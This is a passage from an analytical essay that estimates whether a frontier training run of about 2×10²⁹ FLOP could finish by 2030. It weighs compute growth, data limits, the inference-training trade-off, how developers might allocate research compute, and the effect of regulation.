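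Since then, Hyperion's wait for gas plants and the late first building at Goodnight have been the kind of delays the argument predicts. But developers have not waited for one round of investment to pay off before starting the next. OpenAI's planned spending on computing roughly tripled in 2026, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth almost $900 billion. A company can also order turbines, chips and buildings at the same time, so their lead times overlap.

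Even if the rule is right, the benchmark run could still finish in 2030. To have 14.5 million H100-equivalents for research and as many again for its users, OpenAI would need about 17 times the computing it had at the end of 2025. If its computing grew 2.5 times a year, it would have enough in January 2029. A year's delay per tenfold increase would move that to about April 2030, and a 200-day run would finish that autumn. If its computing grew 1.9 times a year, as its reported spending plan implies, it would have enough in mid-2030 with no further delay, and the run would only just finish by the end of the year.

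Second and Ho also say that their argument applies more to a developer's total computing than to its training runs. They thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years while developers gave them a larger share of that computing.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts the break slightly later. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. Repeating this decade's increase in pretraining would then take until about 2050. The post's title refers to a "data wall" for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A footnote in Epoch AI's 2024 study had already estimated that such models could exhaust the available data in runs a tenth of the size or smaller. Generated data could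 make up the shortfall, but if generating it took as much computing as the training itself, the benchmark run would fit only on the faster chip path.

### What developers may choose to do

These calculations all estimate what a developer could do, but a developer able to do the benchmark run might have better uses for the chips, most obviously serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply in May 2026. A developer that put half its computing into one model for 200 days would give up experiments, and might also have to give up revenue if demand for its products surged.

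*AI in 2030* argues that inference won't crowd out training, because a better-trained model needs less computing to give an equally good answer. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of computing on inference and 1 on training. If ten times as much training allows a tenth as much inference, the developer can get the same results from 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. So developers should keep the two at a similar scale. This is a good reason to expect large training budgets, but it leaves open how much of a budget should go into a single run. The argument also holds only if the trade-off still works at scales nobody has tried.

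Research experiments could also use chips that a record training run would need. In Dean's forecast, training runs' share of the leading company's computing falls from 40% in 2026 to 20% in late 2027, while experiments rise from 6% to 35%. By then AI systems are doing much of the research, and they need computing to test their ideas. The company does no large pretraining run in 2027 and keeps improving the model it trained the year before. A developer in that position could choose to do thousands of smaller runs even if it had enough chips for a record one.

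Developers also choose how long to train. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months, but in every case above, 60 days is too short to reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP. A developer would have to train its next model for much longer, and rivals could release several models in the meantime.

Governments or developers might also decide to slow frontier training. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons the trend might break. Unlike a shortage, a limit on training would let developers keep buying chips to serve their customers. If runs stayed the same size for a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, developers could then attempt a much larger run. A pause that ended by 2029 might therefore leave the 2030 ceiling almost unchanged, unless it also led companies to cancel data centres. A lasting cap on the size of runs would apply regardless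 of how many chips were available.
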